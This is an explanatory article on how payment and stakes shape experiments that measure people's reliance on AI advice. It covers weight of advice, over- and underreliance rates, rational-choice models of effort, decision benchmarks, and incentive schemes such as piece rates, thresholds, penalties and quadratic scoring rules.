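# Hypothetical and Real Stakes in Experiments on Reliance on AI

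## What reliance experiments measure and what their participants stand to lose

Algorithms now give advice on bail, medical treatment and finance, though a person often still makes the final decision. Reliance on AI means acting on that advice. Researchers measure it by behaviour because people may say they trust a system and then ignore its advice, or distrust it and follow the advice anyway. In a typical experiment, participants face a problem whose answer the researchers know, see what an algorithm recommends, and make a final decision. Many participants are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

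### A bail prediction for six cents

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) paid Mechanical Turk workers to assess 50 criminal defendants each. Workers read seven facts about each defendant, including age, race, type of offence and number of prior arrests. They then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, that the defendant would miss the trial or be arrested before it. In the "Update" condition, they next saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Workers earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3; the average bonus was $2.31. The full bonus comes to six cents a case, so a worker could lose about six cents by getting one defendant entirely wrong.

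The workers' answers could not affect the defendants. The cases came from US Department of Justice records for 1990 to 2009, and Noti and Chen used only defendants whom the courts had released, because what happened next is known only for them.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether an arrestee goes home on a promise to return or must post cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field trial on these real decisions, in which court employees gave the judge a printout of algorithmic risk scores and a recommendation when the case number was even. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. By law the judge also considered matters such as the arrestee's ties to the community, and sometimes the prosecutor added details about the arrest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024),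 a later analysis of the trial, reports that judges' decisions sometimes differed from the recommendation whether or not they had seen it. A mistake can deprive an arrestee of liberty or money, or lead to a stranger being injured, but it doesn't change the judge's salary.

Crowd workers used the advice. On a score where 1 is perfect, workers in the Update condition reached 0.77, compared with 0.72 for workers without advice and 0.80 for the algorithm alone. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. This difference can't be attributed to the stakes alone, because judges also have legal training, more information and a different question to answer, and the crowd study is a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the real decision.

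### Two procedures

Noti and Chen's Update condition follows the more common procedure: answer, see the advice, answer again. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. It yields a number called the weight of advice, the distance a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, divided by the whole distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

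Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight a person gave to the advice is the fraction of the distance from their first guess to the advice that they moved in their final answer, so 0 means that the advice changed nothing and 1 that the person adopted it outright. It averaged 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for the same figure from people. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds, 20 pounds below the advice, those weights correspond to final answers of 152 and 149.

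The measure has awkward edges that a reader of such studies should check. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the observation drops out, so cases of agreement vanish from the average. People sometimes move away from the advice, too. Logg and colleagues set the resulting negative values to 0. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, who had people count crowds in photographs, print the formula with absolute values, under which a step away from the advice looks the same as a step towards it. (They also report excluding values below minus one, which that formula cannot produce.)

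The weight of advice alone isn't enough to tell whether people listened too much or too little. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, and anyone who moved only 45 percent of the way toward it was less accurate than they could have been. For advice from one randomly chosen person, the best weight is about 0.5, and people typically give it 0.30 to 0.35. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had averaged the guesses of 314 people. Participants would then have done best to drop their own guesses altogether, but the average weight was 0.34.

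The other common procedure has people choose between their own judgment and the algorithm's. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants estimated a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. The bonus ran from $0.10 for an answer within six ranks of the truth to $1.00 for an exact one. Before seeing any information about the state, they decided whose estimate would determine that bonus. Sixty-six percent chose a statistical model's estimate when the alternative was their own, and 88 percent chose it when the alternative was another participant's.

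In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), participants chose, for each of 30 distorted images, whether to accept the AI's classification or classify the image themselves. In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned six pence, whether it came from the participant or the AI, for a maximum of £1.80.

The choice of procedure matters for studying stakes because it affects how much effort people save by following advice. People who must answer before they see the advice have already put some effort into the case, so following it saves them little. In Holstein and colleagues' design, participants can avoid the work entirely by accepting the AI's answer. A low weight of advice when people must answer first is therefore poor evidence that the same people would think the case through when they could accept the AI's answer instead.

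### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. A person can avoid underreliance by always following the AI, or overreliance by never following it, but either approach makes the other error more likely.

Researchers usually turn these definitions into rates by looking at whether people change an answer they have already given. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered questions with help from two AI systems, adapts its formulas from Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Its overreliance rate is how often teams switched their answer when they had been right and at least one of the AI systems had guessed wrong. Its underreliance rate is how often teams kept their answer when they had been wrong and the correct answer appeared somewhere in the AI output. Ideally,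 both rates are zero. Both require people's unaided answers, and experiments in which people only accept or decline the AI's answer don't record one when they accept.

Holstein and colleagues instead speak of overreliance when people follow the AI even though their own judgment would have led to a better outcome. On that reading, participants lose nothing by accepting a wrong classification of an image they would also have got wrong. The two usages overlap a good deal, but the same behaviour can count as more overreliance under one than under the other.

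*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested physicians on clinical questions, first alone and then with a large language model. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the correct advice 64.3 percent of the time, so underreliance was about 36 percent. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted the advice 64.6 percent of the time, so overreliance was about 35 percent. The overreliance estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for resistance runs from 51 to 78 percent.

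When physicians judged that at least one source cited by the model supported its answer, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, against 34 percent when none did. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time with a supporting source, against 92 percent without one. Physicians with a supporting citation were thus more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. Higher stakes could have the opposite effect, leading people to accept less incorrect advice but also to refuse more correct advice. An experiment that reports only how often people followed the AI would not separate these two changes.

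Algorithm aversion is a general preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found it in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues use the term algorithm appreciation for the opposite, a preference for algorithmic over human advice, and point out that participants in the 2015 study who had not seen any errors were mostly willing to use the algorithm. Since people can lean either way before any money is involved, it is not obvious whether higher stakes should make them rely on algorithms more or less.

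### What a wrong answer costs, and whom

The stakes of a decision are how much it matters, to the decider or to other people, whether the decision is right. They range roughly from hypothetical to token to consequential. With hypothetical stakes, the consequences exist only in the description. For example, Logg and colleagues cite a study in which people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Token stakes are real payments too small to justify much effort, such as the six cents a case that Noti and Chen paid. Consequential stakes are outcomes that matter to the decider or to people outside the study.

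Whether a stake is token or consequential depends on the work involved as well as the amount of money. A dollar may be enough to make one quick guess about airline passengers worth some thought, but it is too little for an hour of difficult cases.

The scale also leaves out who is harmed by a mistake. An investor who follows a bad recommendation loses their own money, while a judge who does so mostly harms someone else and risks a guilty conscience, a damaged reputation or perhaps a reversal on appeal. A cash bonus for correct answers puts a participant in something like the investor's position, with very little money at stake, but doesn't reproduce the judge's.

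| Study | Decision | Cost of an error to the decider | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noti and Chen | Risk estimates for 50 past defendants | About six cents a case at most | None |
| Holstein and colleagues, baseline | Accept the AI's answer or classify the image oneself | Six pence an image | None |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Own estimate or the model's | Up to $1.00, once | None |
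| Bogert and colleagues | Size of a crowd in a photograph | A worse chance of a $0.50 bonus | None |
| Dane County trial | Release or cash bail | No loss of pay | An arrestee's liberty, other people's safety |

Researchers nevertheless apply results from the upper rows of the table to decisions like the one in the last row. Bogert and colleagues paid participants $1.50, with an extra $0.50 for the most accurate fifth. Participants knew that there was a bonus but not how much it was. The study found that people leaned more on an algorithm than on the average guess of a crowd as the counting got harder. In their discussion, the researchers mention medical diagnosis, bail and stock picking, and warn decision-makers that they are probably predisposed to lean on algorithms for difficult problems. That may be true, but it assumes that the same people would rely on the AI to the same degree if they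 stood to lose something from errors, which the experiment did not test.

### How studies pay

Few published experiments are set up to answer this question. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with the help of AI. They started from an existing list of papers up to 2021 and added others from the main conferences on human-computer interaction and related fields. Their search ended in November 2023, so the review misses later work such as Holstein and colleagues' experiment.

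Of the 97 papers, 83 mention base pay, the sum a participant receives for finishing, and 52 mention a bonus, most often for accuracy. Forty-seven mention both. The other 36 papers that mention base pay, more than a third of the total, mention no bonus, so a careless participant in those experiments apparently earned as much as a careful one. However, some of these experiments may have paid a bonus that the paper doesn't mention. (Kaur and colleagues print 41 for this group, but their own totals imply 36.) Eight papers contain nothing about pay.

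Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how pay affected, or might have affected, the results. Some of these caution that crowd workers face lower stakes than people at work, or offer weak motivation as a possible reason for a finding. A few deliberately varied the payment. One of them found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found no effect of the amount at stake on people's trust in a model, at least within the narrow range it tested. Kaur and colleagues note that such experiments differed in task, field and outcome measured, so it is hard to say whether the money or something else explains the disagreement.

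## Working out whether participants are paid enough to think for themselves

However well a study pays for correct answers, participants have a reason to think for themselves only if that is more likely to produce a correct answer than accepting the AI's. Holstein and colleagues combine pay, effort and accuracy in a short model of a rational participant. They took its outline from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal et al., 2020), which is about how to train an AI that people will work with, and applied it to pay. In the 2020 model, people either accept the AI's answer quickly or spend time on a more reliable answer of their own. They may do better overall with a less accurate AI if it is right more often on the cases where they accept its answer.

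### When accepting the advice pays

For each case, the participant can accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone. A right answer earns a reward g, and a wrong answer costs a penalty b, which is zero if the experimenter deducts nothing for errors. Solving also has an effort cost c, the time and mental work that the case takes, expressed in money. On average the two choices yield:

accept: P(AI right) × g − P(AI wrong) × b

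solve: P(self right) × g − P(self wrong) × b − c

Being right instead of wrong is worth g + b, because the participant collects the reward and avoids the penalty. This sum is the stake. Solving raises the expected payoff by the stake times the difference between the two probabilities, and lowers it by c. A participant who wants the highest expected payoff therefore accepts the AI's answer whenever

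P(AI right) ≥ P(self right) − c / (g + b)

If thinking took no effort, the last term would disappear, and the participant would follow the AI or their own judgment, whichever was more likely to be right. If it takes any effort, accepting the AI's answer can be the better choice even when the AI is less accurate than the participant.

A participant who would classify 85 percent of images correctly can still do better by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing, and solving takes four seconds, worth 1p at £9 an hour, then solving yields 0.85 × 6p − 1p = 4.1p on average and accepting yields 0.75 × 6p = 4.5p. Accepting is better whenever the AI's accuracy is above 85 percent minus one sixth, or about 68 percent. Over 30 images, a participant who always accepts gives up 18p in expected bonuses and saves two minutes,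 without having misjudged either the AI or themselves.

The extra effort costs 1p and raises accuracy by ten percentage points, so thinking breaks even at a stake of 10p, a tenth of which is 1p. In general, the break-even stake is c divided by the participant's advantage over the AI. The table gives this stake for four seconds of effort and for 20 seconds, the time per image that Holstein and colleagues assumed when they set their payments.

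| Participant right alone | AI right | Break-even stake, 4 seconds (1p) | Break-even stake, 20 seconds (5p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 3.3p | 17p |
| 85% | 75% | 10p | 50p |
| 85% | 83% | 50p | £2.50 |
| 70% | 80% | None | None |

With a flat fee, the stake is zero, because participants earn nothing extra for working on the cases. If only money and effort mattered, their best choice would be to accept every answer from the AI. Many do work on the cases, presumably because they like to be right, feel they owe the researcher some effort, or worry that their submission will be rejected. These motives act like a stake that the experimenter didn't set and can't observe.

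Holstein and colleagues' figures suggest that people don't value their time so simply. If solving an image costs 5p and a correct answer earns 6p, even someone certain to solve it correctly would do better by accepting advice that is right one time in five. Yet participants who had no extra bonus for solving accepted the AI's answer only about half the time. Perhaps they needed less than 20 seconds, or perhaps they had already set the time aside for the study and didn't value it at a wage. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort is subjective, is hard to observe and varies from person to person. An experimenter can at least time people on unaided cases in a pilot and treat the wage calculation as a rough guide.

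### When the AI is better than the participant

Suppose instead that the participant is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. At 6p a case, accepting the AI's answer yields 4.8p and solving the case yields 3.2p. At £10 a case, accepting yields £8.00 and solving £6.99. Solving is worse than accepting at any stake, and the difference grows as the stake rises.

A participant who accepts every answer from this AI will follow all of its errors, and the usual definition counts each of those as overreliance. So if raising the pay doesn't reduce overreliance, participants may have been behaving sensibly at both pay levels. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds on Fok and Weld's 2023 distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends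 on whether following the AI was the better choice given what the person could know. Holstein and colleagues' model concerns strategy, but most published overreliance rates are based on outcomes.

However, the stake can affect whether the participant or the AI is more accurate. Imagine that the participant is right 70 percent of the time after four seconds and 90 percent of the time after 20 seconds, and that the AI's accuracy is somewhere in between. For a few pence, the participant would answer quickly and do worse than the AI, so accepting its answer would be the better choice. Once the stake passes 50p, the extra accuracy is worth the extra 16 seconds. An experimenter who measures unaided accuracy at token pay may therefore conclude that an AI outperforms people who would beat it if the answer mattered to them.

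### What the model predicts for higher stakes

As the stake rises, participants should solve more of the cases on which they are better than the AI, starting with those where their advantage is largest, and keep accepting the AI's answer on the rest. Accuracy should rise, but by less and less. By accepting the AI's answer, a rational participant gives up at most c / (g + b) in accuracy on any one case, which is the cost of effort divided by the stake. If participants value the effort of solving a case at 1p, that is 17 percentage points at a 6p stake, five points at 20p and one point at £1. Raising the stake from £1 to £100 could therefore change many decisions but barely change the number of correct answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a similar cost-benefit analysis and includes an experiment that varied the bonus.

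The prediction is different when people must answer before they see the advice. They have already made the effort by then, so whatever the stakes, they should follow whichever answer is more likely to be right. Higher pay could still make them work harder on their first answers, and the more those answers improved, the more reason they would have to give the advice less weight.

Holstein and colleagues assume that participants know, in each case, how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. An experimenter can provide the first probability by showing the AI's confidence, if it is calibrated so that answers given with 75 percent confidence are right about 75 percent of the time. Participants still have to guess the second. The model also assumes that people are rational and that their payoff is a simple sum of rewards, penalties and effort. Holstein and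 colleagues note that biases and attitudes to risk could violate these assumptions.

Risk aversion doesn't reverse the effect of higher stakes. A case can only turn out right or wrong, so the choice that makes a right answer more likely is also the safer one. But a risk-averse person may value a £100 stake at less than a hundred times a £1 stake, and so need more money before thinking is worth the effort.

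The assumption that effort improves answers is weaker. Holstein and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2015), who found that performance pay improved crowd work only on tasks where extra effort produces better work. A person who has no idea how many airline passengers leave from Nebraska won't find out by thinking harder, whatever the bonus. Where effort does help, older evidence suggests pay can increase it. Stone and Ziebart (1995), whom Holstein and colleagues also cite, found that people whose pay depended on their performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people who received rewards at random.

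### Reasons why higher stakes could make decisions worse

People sometimes do worse when a lot depends on the result, which psychologists call choking. In the model, P(self right) would fall as the stake rose. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time for pennies might be right 74 percent of the time for a month's wages, and would then do better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. If they didn't notice the decline, they would keep solving the problems themselves and make more errors than they had at low pay.

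Higher pay could also lead overconfident participants to make worse decisions. Suppose a participant believes they are right 85 percent of the time but is really right 75 percent of the time, and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If the stake is 6p and they value the effort of thinking at 1p, thinking seems worthwhile to them only if the AI is right less than about 68 percent of the time. They therefore accept its answers, which is the right choice. Above a stake of 20p, thinking seems worthwhile, so they solve the cases themselves and their accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent. The problem would grow if working hard on an answer made people more confident in it without making them right more often.

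The model also assumes that only the correctness of the decision matters, not who could be held responsible for it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) drop this assumption in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. An error is worse for the person if they made it against the algorithm's recommendation. This may be because they could face an audit or public backlash, or because they treat the recommendation as the default and feel losses relative to it more keenly than gains.

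Without the extra cost, a judge releases a defendant if the chance of a bad outcome is at most

(cost of needless jailing) / (cost of needless jailing + cost of a bad release)

If needlessly jailing a defendant counts as a loss of 1 and a bad release as a loss of 4, a judge minimizes expected loss by jailing anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. An extra penalty of 5 for a bad release when the algorithm recommended jail lowers that limit to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 percent. A judge who puts such a defendant's risk at 15 percent, after taking the recommendation into account, will jail someone they would otherwise have released. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people in this position follow recommendations too much and make less use of what they know that the algorithm doesn't.

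What a higher stake does here depends on what rises with it. If both basic costs go up tenfold and the penalty for deviating stays at 5, the limit returns to about 18 percent and blame hardly matters. If the penalty goes up tenfold as well, the limit stays at 10 percent, and if it grows faster than the other costs, the judge defers even more. A bonus for accuracy in an online experiment resembles the case where only the basic costs rise. In a court or a hospital, blame may well grow with the seriousness of the decision. (The opposite is possible too. If the public were harsher on a doctor who had followed a machine into error, the penalty would fall on agreeing with it, and doctors would defer too little.)

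| What higher stakes bring | How often people follow the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A better return on effort | Less often, on cases where they are better than the AI | Rises, then levels off |
| Pressure | More often, if they notice that they are doing worse | Falls on the cases they solve |
| Overconfidence | Less often, whether the advice is right or wrong | Falls where the AI is better |
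| Blame for deviating | More often, whether the advice is right or wrong | Falls where people know something the AI doesn't |

If people follow the AI less when they are paid more, they may be thinking well or may have become overconfident. An experimenter can tell which by looking at the cases where the AI does better than they do, since a rational participant would keep accepting its answers there.

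### What perfect use of the advice would earn

Before calling behaviour an error, a researcher needs to know how well someone could have done with the same information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, calculate this by imagining a perfectly rational participant who does the experiment twice. The first time, the participant knows only how often each outcome occurs and makes the choice that is best on average, and their expected score is the rational baseline. The second time, they also see the information on each case and use it perfectly, and their expected score is the rational benchmark. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) likewise subtracts the baseline from the benchmark to define the value of a piece of information for a decision.

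Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary study in which participants decide on each trial whether to salt a car park overnight. They lose 100 points if they don't salt it and it freezes, and 10 if they salt it and it doesn't. The chance of frost is about 0.6, 5, 11 or 16 percent, each equally often. A participant who never looks at the forecast should never salt, and loses 7.96 points a trial on average. One who reads the forecast perfectly salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69. If the researchers pay $1 a trial minus a cent for each point lost, the first participant earns $0.920 a trial on average and the second earns $0.943, which is 2.3 cents, or 2.5 percent, more.

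Some real studies also pay participants little extra for using the information they are shown. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had participants decide when to leave for a bus, using various displays of its likely arrival time. Wu and colleagues calculated that over all 40 decisions, perfect use of the displays would earn 4 to 28 cents more than the best fixed departure time, depending on the scenario. That was always less than a tenth of what a participant could earn without looking. A participant who ignored the displays could also reach 90 to 96 percent of the best possible score, so it is less impressive that half of the decisions made with one of the displays scored above 95 percent. In a fantasy sports study by Kale and colleagues (2021), by contrast, looking at the charts raised expected pay from $1.66 to $2.17, which Wu and colleagues judged a reasonable incentive.

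By this calculation, attention to the algorithm in Noti and Chen's bail experiment was also worth less than six cents a case. If the bonus rose in proportion to the score, as the average payout suggests, going from the workers' unaided 0.72 to the algorithm's 0.80 was worth 24 cents over 50 defendants, or about half a cent per defendant.

Guo and colleagues set the baseline for AI advice at the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own answer. Their benchmark is the score of someone who picks the better bet in every case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that an AI's accuracy when working alone is usually the wrong measure of its value as an assistant. That value depends on combining its advice with what the person already knows, so even an accurate AI adds little if its advice reflects only what the person already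 knows.

Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. On 50 of the questions the participant is right 80 percent of the time, and on the other 50 the AI is right 70 percent of the time. A participant who always keeps their own answer gets 55 right, and one who always follows the AI gets 45, so the baseline is 55. Someone who could tell the two kinds of question apart would get 40 + 35 = 75.

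A participant who follows the AI on 60 questions, 40 where it is the better bet and 20 where it isn't, can expect 59 correct answers, 16 short of the benchmark. Anyone who follows the AI 60 times can expect at most 69, by following it on all 50 questions where it is better and on ten others. So six of the missing answers come from following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other ten come from following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 20 answers, which gives 30 and 50 percent.

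Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, which suggests that the task was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose an AI about as accurate as their participants. On questions from a law school admission test, participants beat the baseline but gained only a small part of what was possible. They followed the AI more often than was optimal, as the original study had suggested, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

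The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), was about predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who answered before they saw the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, and a slightly higher discrimination loss. (When nearly every case is unique, the benchmark can come out too high, because a calculation based on the experiment's own data treats the outcome of each case as foreseeable. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.)

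Neither the baseline nor the benchmark includes the cost of effort. In the example of the 100 questions, using the advice perfectly gives 20 more correct answers, worth £1.20 at 6p each. If telling the two kinds of question apart takes four seconds a question, the effort costs £1.00, which leaves a gain of 20p. At five seconds the effort costs £1.25, and a rational participant wouldn't try to tell them apart. The shortfall from the benchmark is therefore an upper limit on the loss from error, and at token stakes much of it may come from participants skipping effort that wasn't worth making.

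Participants can also miss the benchmark because researchers never gave them the information they needed to reach it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in how people decided, but only ten of those gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. To work it out, people need to know what they can choose, what can happen, how the researchers will score each combination, and how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues recommend explaining the scoring even if no money depends on it, since participants will otherwise make different guesses about what to aim for. They also advise researchers to judge decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants.

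Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study about booking flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. They know that the AI predicts delays with 80 percent accuracy, and they see its confidence in each prediction. But they don't know how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure takes account of which way the AI predicted. The AI may be right more often when it predicts an on-time flight than when it predicts a delay, so even a rational participant couldn't tell when to follow it. Researchers who saw people accept wrong predictions in this study would have no grounds for calling it a bias. Hullman and colleagues recommend showing participants the probability that each prediction is correct for that flight, and telling them that this is what the number means.

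## Choosing how, and how much, to pay for accuracy

After working out how large a stake would make thinking worth the effort, a researcher still has to decide what the money depends on. Two experiments that each offer up to £3 for 30 cases can give participants very different reasons to think about a given case, because the payment rule determines how much one more right answer adds to their earnings. Researchers seldom explain this choice in their papers. Kaur and colleagues found that researchers mostly set base pay by rule of thumb, without saying how they arrived at the amount.

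### Flat fees, piece rates and random draws

A flat fee gives participants a reason to finish quickly, and how careful they are depends on their own motivation, which is stronger in some groups than in others. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 studies that varied performance pay, points out that volunteers are probably more motivated than students who take part for course credit or people stopped by an interviewer in a shopping centre.

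A bonus for each correct answer puts the same stake on every case, regardless of how the participant did on earlier ones. It is easy to explain and analyse, but researchers tend to spread it over so many cases that each is worth little. A budget of £3 per person comes to 10p a case over 30 cases, or 50p a case over six. Asking fewer questions is therefore the cheapest way to raise the stake, although the researcher then needs more participants to collect the same number of answers.

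Some researchers pay for only one answer, which they draw at random at the end. With a £3 prize for one of 30 answers, getting each answer right is worth 10p on average, the same as if every correct answer earned 10p, although £3 sounds like a bigger stake. The draw stops participants from hedging, for instance by accepting the AI's answer in half of the cases and rejecting it in the rest to be sure of earning something. Camerer and Hogarth had the impression that random payment motivates people about as well as small payments for every choice, at least when the choices are simple. They thought paying a few participants a lot might work even better, if people overestimate their chance of being picked, but they wanted more careful tests of both ideas.

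### Thresholds and tournaments

Suppose participants earn £3 if they get at least 24 of 30 cases right, and nothing otherwise. One case then matters only to someone who gets exactly 23 of the other 29 right. For a participant who is right 80 percent of the time, the chance of that is 18 percent, so each case is worth about 54p at the start. It is worth about 5p to someone who is right 60 percent of the time and less than a penny to someone who is right 95 percent of the time. Participants who keep count have no financial reason to try after their 24th right answer or their seventh wrong one.

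In a reliance experiment, the AI can make the threshold too easy to reach. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a participant who accepts every answer has a 97 percent chance of earning the £3 and almost no reason to look for its mistakes.

A threshold can also discourage people who think they are failing. In *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991), participants saw a number on each trial, chose another number in response, and received a score of 500 minus a multiple of their squared error. An error of 50 gave a score of 475 under lenient scoring and minus 750 under exacting scoring. One experiment paid participants only if their average score was above zero. This bonus improved performance under lenient scoring but not under exacting scoring. The pattern disappeared when the pay distinguished less sharply between good and bad performance. Hogarth and colleagues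 argue that people who keep getting bad scores keep changing their strategy, and that money makes them change it more.

A tournament pays only the best performers. Bogert and colleagues gave their bonus to the most accurate fifth of participants, and one of the papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed offered large bonuses to the two people who made the most virtual money. In a reliance experiment, where everyone receives the same advice, a tournament can reward people for rejecting advice that is probably right. Suppose ten participants compete for a £10 prize, which they split if they tie. If all ten accept every answer from the AI, each gets £1. If one of them instead contradicts the AI on a single yes-or-no question that it has an 80 percent chance of getting right, that person has a 20 percent chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth £2 on average. A researcher might mistake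 this choice for algorithm aversion. Camerer and Hogarth note that tournaments should encourage risk-taking in theory, but that nobody had investigated very carefully whether they do.

### Losses and the option to decline

A loss-framed bonus gives participants £1.80 at the start and takes back 6p for each error over 30 cases. Participants earn the same as they would with 6p for each right answer, but people often mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, so the frame may make them more careful. Camerer and Hogarth could not say how earning and losing differ, because university ethics committees object to experiments in which participants lose money. Taking back part of a starting sum avoids this objection, but the sum has to be large enough to last. If participants start with £1 and lose 20p for each error, they have no money left to lose after five errors.

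With a real penalty it makes sense to let people decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs 18p, and declining earns nothing. Writing g for the reward and b for the penalty as before, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right exceeds

b / (g + b)

which here is 18/24, or 75 percent. The same limit applies to advice. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time gains 1.2p a case on average, and with an AI that is right 70 percent of the time they lose 1.2p a case.

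Penalties are a cheap way to raise the stake. Under this rule, a correct answer earns 24p more than a wrong one, yet a participant who answers every case and gets 85 percent right costs the researcher only 2.4p a case. A plain bonus of 24p per correct answer would cost about 20p a case. The option to decline also makes the task more like jobs in which a person can refer a doubtful case to a colleague.

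The drawback is that cautious people will decline more often, mostly on the hard cases. Overreliance can then fall because participants skip the cases where the AI misleads them, even if no one has become better at spotting its errors. Researchers who use this rule need to report how often people declined, and to measure accuracy both over all cases and over only the answered ones.

### Paying for honest probabilities

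Many reliance experiments ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, as Noti and Chen did with defendants. A researcher who simply paid for the report that lands closest to the truth would make it worthwhile to exaggerate, since the truth is always 0 or 100 percent. Someone who thinks a flight has a 70 percent chance of being late would do best to say 100. Quadratic scoring removes this temptation by making the penalty grow with the square of the error. With a £1 prize and a reported probability q, the participant earns

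£1 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens

£1 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't

The table shows the earnings of a participant whose true belief is 70 percent.

| Reported probability | Paid if it happens | Paid if it doesn't | Average at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75p | 75p | 75p |
| 60% | 84p | 64p | 78p |
| 70% | 91p | 51p | 79p |
| 80% | 96p | 36p | 78p |
| 90% | 99p | 19p | 75p |
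| 100% | £1.00 | 0p | 70p |

Reporting 70 percent earns the most, so the rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that people earn most by reporting what they believe. But misreporting costs little. The average loss is the prize times the square of the misreport, so with a £1 prize, a ten-point misreport costs 1p and a 20-point misreport costs 4p. The prize would have to be £10 for a ten-point misreport to cost 10p.

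Another weakness of the rule is that it is incentive-compatible only for people who care solely about their average earnings. A participant who dislikes risk may prefer to report 50 percent and collect 75p for certain. The binarized scoring rule avoids this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so the 91p and 51p in the table become a 91 percent and a 51 percent chance. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report their true belief, whatever their attitude to risk.

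Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs truthfully. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability, with an $8 prize at stake. A student who was told 80 percent only had to report 80 percent, so any other report was a mistake or a deliberate distortion.

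Participants who could see the chance of winning that each report they considered would give them misreported 41.5 percent of the time, and 53 percent of the time when the true figure was not 50. Those who also had a calculator for their overall chance of winning misreported 32.5 percent of the time. Misreporting was lowest, at 21.7 percent, among participants who weren't shown these chances. They knew the size of the prize and were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning it. Another group learned the chances gradually, from feedback after each round, and their misreports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

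Most of the false reports by people who saw the numbers leaned towards 50 percent. Danz and colleagues illustrate the temptation with someone whose true belief is 99 percent. Reporting 89 percent raises their chance of the prize from 2 to 21 percent if the unlikely urn turns up, and lowers it from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if the likely one does. People who find it hard to combine the two chances, or who want some insurance, may well take that trade. One participant wrote that reporting 50 percent gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and mostly gave reports close to 50 percent. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirms the pull towards the middle.

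The distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition that had originally found men more overconfident than women. They found the gap again when participants saw no payment numbers, but not when participants saw them.

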